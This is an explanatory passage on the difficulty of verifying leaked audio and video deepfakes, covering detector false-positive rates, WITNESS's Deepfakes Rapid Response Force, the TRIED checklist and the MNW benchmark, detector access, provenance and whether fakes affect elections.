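Even with an accurate detector, a large share of flags can be false alarms if few of the clips it examines are fake. Suppose a detector is right 90% of the time on both real and fake recordings, and 20 of 100 disputed clips are fake. On average, it flags 18 of the 20 fakes and 8 of the 80 real recordings, so 18 of its 26 flags (69%) are correct. If only 5 of the 100 clips are fake, it flags an average of 4.5 fakes and 9.5 real recordings, so about a third of its flags are correct.

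The same calculation for other levels of accuracy gives these illustrative results:

| Accuracy on both real and fake clips | Correct flags if 20 in 100 clips are fake | Correct flags if 5 in 100 clips are fake |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 27% | 7% |
| 90% | 69% | 32% |
| 95% | 83% | 50% |

Nobody has published what proportion of the recordings in WITNESS's cases are real. Gregory told Congress that false claims of AI were the most common type of case, and Wojciak and anlen wrote two years later that mislabelling of authentic content was rising faster than AI manipulation. If most disputed clips are real, experts should be wary of relying on a flag from one detector. A false positive could also do serious harm, because a politician lying about a real recording could show reporters a forensic report that supports the lie.

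A "no sign of AI" result is more reliable in this situation. In the example with 20 fakes, the detector clears 74 clips, 72 of which are real. But it would also clear an impersonator's voice or a skilful edit. This helps explain why Wojciak and anlen say it is far harder to build a positive case for authenticity than to find signs of manipulation.

### Newer video

Many of these weaknesses now affect video too. In 2023, Gregory told Congress that most people still couldn't make a realistic video of a complex scene without significant resources or skills. Google's Veo 3 and OpenAI's Sora 2, both released in 2025, made this much easier. They generate longer scenes with matching speech and movement. Wojciak and anlen say one of the most convincing AI news videos the Force had seen showed a fake anchor discussing Ecuador's referendum, with steady lighting and believable gestures.

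Poor copies also make video hard to analyze. The Force couldn't reach a conclusion about a clip of the Russian politician Vladimir Medinsky making an obscene gesture, because the resolution was too low. A clip of Israeli strikes on a street in Tehran turned out to be a recording of security footage playing on a monitor, much like the Morales call.

Having a picture to examine may not make video easier to verify. Many video detectors are designed to analyse faces, so they are ineffective on explosions, fires and night-time operations, which are common in war footage. Forgers can also use AI to replace just one small area of a still image. Wojciak and anlen found such changes exceptionally difficult to detect in a photograph of Ukrainian children holding signs and in another of Nigerian officials at a conference. Harmless edits can cause false positives, too. A detector flagged a video from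 a Georgian court case because someone had blurred parts of it and drawn a red circle to highlight a detail.

Fakes are now easy to make in video as well as audio, and detectors fail on low-quality copies of both. A politician can also plausibly claim that a video was made with AI, which Gregory thought unlikely in early 2024. But audio still has no equivalent of reverse image search, as Gregory pointed out, and a private phone call still offers fewer contextual clues than most videos.

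## The response capacity Gregory calls for

When a private call leaks and nothing outside the recording can confirm it, a reporter needs forensic help, which few local newsrooms have. Even experts may need several days, and Gregory warned Congress that malicious actors can easily exploit this delay. He described a "detection equity" gap, in which some of the people who most need tools to detect AI media don't have them. The gap includes skills, because a journalist with a detector must also know when to distrust its score and how to explain the result to the public.

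### How the Force handles a recording

WITNESS started the Deepfakes Rapid Response Force in March 2023 to narrow this gap. The Force takes cases from journalists, fact-checkers and human rights groups, not from the general public. WITNESS's page *Deepfake Rapid Response Force* says it targets content that could contribute to violence or affect democracy and human rights. WITNESS also looks for difficult cases, and its recruitment form for new members, *Expression of interest*, said the Force analyses "some of the most difficult" ones.

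One such case was a leaked recording from Cambodia in which a former prime minister allegedly ordered an assassination. *Five Real-World Failures Expose Need for Effective Detection of AI-Generated Media* (anlen, 2025) reports that some tools could not analyse it because they did not support Khmer, and that noise and compression caused further problems for the models. The Force sends a case to several teams, which use their own software and reach their own conclusions, so the inquiry can continue even if one team fails. Teams can also decline a case, and *TRIED* (anlen and Wojciak, 2025) reports that some experts did not take on files whose quality was too low for a reliable result.

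The experts also check their tools' results. When a detector flagged a recording of Ghana's president before a general election, the analysts recognised the result as a false positive. WITNESS staff then explained the technical findings to the fact-checker in plain language, including any limits that might explain why tools disagreed.

A public dataset gives the Force's cases one of three labels. Gregory co-wrote the paper describing it, *Introducing the MNW Benchmark for AI Forensics* (Roca, Postiglione et al., 2025), with researchers from Microsoft, Northwestern University and elsewhere. "Likely manipulated" means experts found evidence of AI, and "likely authentic" means they did not. "Inconsistent" covers cases they could not settle, for instance because of compression or an unfamiliar language. "Likely authentic" is too strong a name, since an impersonator's voice or a cut-up recording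 could receive the same label.

The journalist decides how to present all this to the public. Rest of World printed each team's verdict on the Indian politician's recordings, so readers could see where the teams disagreed. The Mexican outlet Animal Político reported that a recording attributed to Margarita González, a candidate in Morelos, had signs of digital manipulation, but did not call it a fake in its headline. Fact-checkers often want more than a verdict. Wojciak and anlen write that fact-checkers asked for a detailed analysis to show their readers even for a clearly manipulated video of Burkina Faso's leader, Ibrahim Traoré.

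### Unpaid experts and rising demand

By 2025, more than 40 experts and other members were donating their time and software to the Force. WITNESS's *Overview of TRIED* lists India, Mexico, Ghana, Sudan, Ukraine, Venezuela and Georgia among the countries served. Partners in Africa sent 30% of the cases analysed, those in Asia and Europe 28% each, and those in Latin America 14%. The total was small. WITNESS's launch statement, *New Global Benchmark Sets Standard for Truly Effective AI Detection*, mentions "over 40 real-world cases", or roughly two a month over the Force's first two years.

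The obvious objection is that volunteers can't keep up. In Brazil alone, the fact-checkers at Agência Lupa and the educational foundation FAAP found at least 40 viral AI-generated political videos and images between February and June 2026, and detection tools frequently missed them, according to OECD's *AI-Generated Political Deepfakes Spread Misinformation Ahead of Brazil's Election* (2026). That is about as many items in five months as the Force's published record covers in two years. The comparison is a little unfair because many viral fakes don't need a panel of forensic experts. The Brazilian count also covered only videos and images, so we can't tell from it how many fake phone calls were circulating.

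On September 24, 2026, WITNESS announced its first regional Force, in Brazil, ahead of the country's October elections, according to its *Reality Check*. Brazilian forensic experts work with Brazilian fact-checkers, which should help with the language problems that hampered the global group. But launching so close to the vote left little time to prepare. Money is also a limit, since WITNESS has said that adding members to the global Force depends on available resources.

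India's Deepfakes Analysis Unit takes suspicious audio and video directly from the public through a WhatsApp tipline. The Misinformation Combat Alliance, a coalition of Indian fact-checkers and publishers, launched the tipline in March 2024 with support from Meta. The unit consults outside forensic experts on difficult items. A public tipline suits audio well because cloned voices often spread in private chats that fact-checkers can't see. The Force, by contrast, hears about a clip only after a journalist or activist has noticed it.

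But a tipline brings in more clips without adding people who can analyse a noisy phone call. The two models would work better together, with paid local staff handling routine clips and passing the few hard, high-stakes leaks to specialists.

### What TRIED asks of a detector

WITNESS turned its casework into TRIED, short for Truly Innovative and Effective AI Detection. In a later conference version, anlen and Wojciak explain that they drew on Force cases from March 2023 to April 2025 and on interviews with fact-checkers and expert teams. They call TRIED a benchmark, but it is a checklist for developers and regulators and doesn't give a detector a score. It has six parts, which the Force's experience helps explain:

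| What a good detector should do | Experience behind it |
|---|---|
| Work on the noisy, compressed files people actually share | Models could not settle a Sudanese walkie-talkie recording because radio audio differed from their training data |
| Explain its results and limits, and avoid a bare "real" or "fake" | Fact-checkers often struggled to interpret confidence scores |
| Be affordable and easy to use, preferably offline too | A fact-checker considered a voice tool exclusionary because it required Python programming |
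| Perform fairly across languages and groups of people | Some tools could not process the Khmer recording |
| Get regular updates, and leave public use when these stop | Some teams updated their models for noisy audio after cases from Sudan, India and Nigeria |
| Support other methods of verification | Human analysts caught the false positive in Ghana |

Audio made up 64% of the cases analysed, videos 31% and images 5%. Detection tools failed or gave unreliable results in 36% of all cases. WITNESS gives no separate failure rate for audio, and it can't be calculated from these figures. Apart from the Sudanese case, every failure could have involved videos or images, which together also make up 36% of cases. If every failure involved audio instead, the tools failed on 56% of the audio cases. The figures therefore don't show that detectors did worse on audio than on video. With about 40 cases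 in total, a single case would also shift each percentage by more than two points.

Experts can sometimes resolve a case even when a detection tool fails. In a third of cases, they used other methods, such as examining metadata or tracking related accounts. When detectors disagreed about a photograph of a Ukrainian soldier, analysts traced the accounts that shared it, looked for images in a similar style and concluded that the picture was authentic. A leaked call offers fewer of these options, and anlen and Wojciak note that fact-checkers often have to rely mainly on detectors for fabricated calls. So even if the tools failed equally often on audio and video, more of the failed audio cases would probably stay unresolved, which supports Gregory's view that audio is especially hard to verify.

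The dataset from Roca and colleagues is closer to a conventional benchmark. The team made 250 clips with each of 40 voice-generation methods, for a total of 10,000 fakes. They then made three altered copies of every clip: one with artificial noise, one with everyday background sounds, and one at a different speed. That gives developers 40,000 fakes from a wide range of software.

The 40,000 clips are still a poor imitation of leaked calls. Half last less than about 2.6 seconds, and the alterations don't include re-recording through a second phone. All of them are fake, so a developer can use them to measure how often a detector misses a fake, but would need authentic recordings to measure how often it wrongly flags a real voice. The Force's cases include some recordings that experts labeled "likely authentic", but that label is their judgement and not independent proof.

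### Who gets access

Gregory wants journalists, community leaders and election officials around the world to have detectors, but he doesn't want the tools to be available to everyone. He argued that people who make fakes would test their work on any public detector until it passed, which would make the detector "useless to everybody".

Some evidence supports this. anlen and Wojciak report that cropping an AI-generated image, or lowering its resolution, changed a public detector's result from fake to authentic. A forger who can run such checks repeatedly doesn't need to know how the detector works. But restricting access gives only partial protection. Roca and colleagues found that image alterations designed to fool one detector sometimes fool others, so a forger could practise on a public tool and then get past a private one.

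The policy also conflicts with parts of TRIED. A detector that works offline would help a reporter with a poor internet connection, but a forger who got a copy could test fakes on it indefinitely. Openness about how a detector works could also help forgers. anlen and Wojciak recommend that developers disclose a tool's purpose and the kinds of media it can handle, but not the exact training data or the signs of manipulation it looks for. Outsiders then can't fully check a verdict, which gives a politician another reason to reject it. Having independent teams reach the same answer by different methods would partly address this.

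Gregory's proposal doesn't say who should decide who gets access. WITNESS decides for the Force, and companies decide when they choose their customers and set their prices. A government licence would be riskier. Election officials are on Gregory's list, but in some countries they answer to the politicians whose leaked calls are in dispute. A body run by journalists and forensic experts from several countries would be harder for one government to control, though someone would still have to decide who counts as a journalist.

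### Provenance and legal responsibility

Gregory's second demand is for provenance, information attached to a file that records how it was made and edited, and whether AI was used. He has worked on C2PA, a technical standard that adds cryptographically signed data to a file so that later tampering leaves evidence. AI companies can also put invisible watermarks in what their tools generate. He wants these systems to record how a file was made, not who made it. He told Congress that provenance should always be optional for material made without AI, because activists may need to stay anonymous or remove details that could endanger someone.

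This protects people who leak recordings, but provenance will seldom authenticate a leak. Someone who secretly records a minister has good reason not to attach data about the time and device. If they do, a messaging app may strip it out, and re-recording the audio creates a new file without it. Gregory warned against treating missing provenance as a sign of falsehood. A politician could easily use that argument against a genuine leak.

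A watermark could be more useful against fakes. If a cloning company marked all its output and the mark survived compression and re-recording, a checker could quickly identify that company's clones. Forgers could still use software that adds no mark, so an unmarked recording might be real or fake. Wojciak and anlen wrote at the end of 2025 that provenance was still far from widely or consistently adopted.

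Gregory's third demand is a "pipeline of responsibility", with legal duties for everyone from the developers of AI models to the companies that build apps on them and the platforms that spread the results. He said governments must ensure transparency, accountability and liability at every stage. He argues that the public and newsrooms shouldn't have to do all the forensic work while the companies that make and distribute the tools do little.

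Such duties could produce evidence about a disputed recording that no detector can. A cloning service might be able to search its records for a matching clip, and a platform might still hold the first copy uploaded, before anyone forwarded or re-recorded it. Gregory did not propose these particular duties, and both would need limits to protect users' privacy. They would not settle every case, because a search that found no match would rule out only that service, and someone can run open-source cloning software at home, where no company keeps records.

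WITNESS has taken these ideas to lawmakers. On August 17, 2026, it submitted a statement supporting California's SB 1000, a bill on AI transparency, and recommending changes to it. It has also joined working groups on a European code of practice for AI-generated content. The groups' topics include how AI providers should identify such content and how platforms should label deepfakes, according to WITNESS's *News and Events*. These labels will help most with fakes from companies that comply, but they won't verify a real phone call.

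### Whether fakes change elections

Some researchers doubt that political deepfakes justify so much concern. In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024), the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan found no deceptive intent in half of the cases, and argued that people could have made the deceptive content cheaply without AI. That argument is weaker for voices, since a convincing impersonation used to require a skilled mimic. But they were right that a deepfake's existence is no evidence that it changed anyone's vote.

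Gregory largely agrees about the United States. According to the notes for his CRAFTED podcast interview, he thinks deepfakes mostly did not affect the 2024 presidential election, while "cheapfakes", misleading media made with simpler methods than AI, were very common. This fits "Prepare, Don't Panic". Months before the election, he said on PBS that he worried panic was leading to hasty action and eroding trust, which helps people who want to use AI maliciously.

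anlen objects that "AI hadn't swung elections" is the wrong test, because it overlooks journalists and activists who faced serious harm outside the headlines. She cites a vice-presidential candidate in Ghana who dismissed a video of his own speech as a deepfake, although it showed a large crowd from several camera angles and a sign language interpreter. The Force's experts confirmed that the video was authentic. Had only an audio recording of the speech existed, those visual clues would have been missing.

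That is a good reason to have experts ready, whatever effect deepfakes have on votes. The experts' own effect is harder to judge. WITNESS credits the Force with helping to defuse crises, and points to coverage of its findings by Rest of World, Human Rights Watch and the Ghanaian broadcaster GHOne TV. The coverage shows that the findings reached the public, but not how many people changed their minds about a recording because of them.
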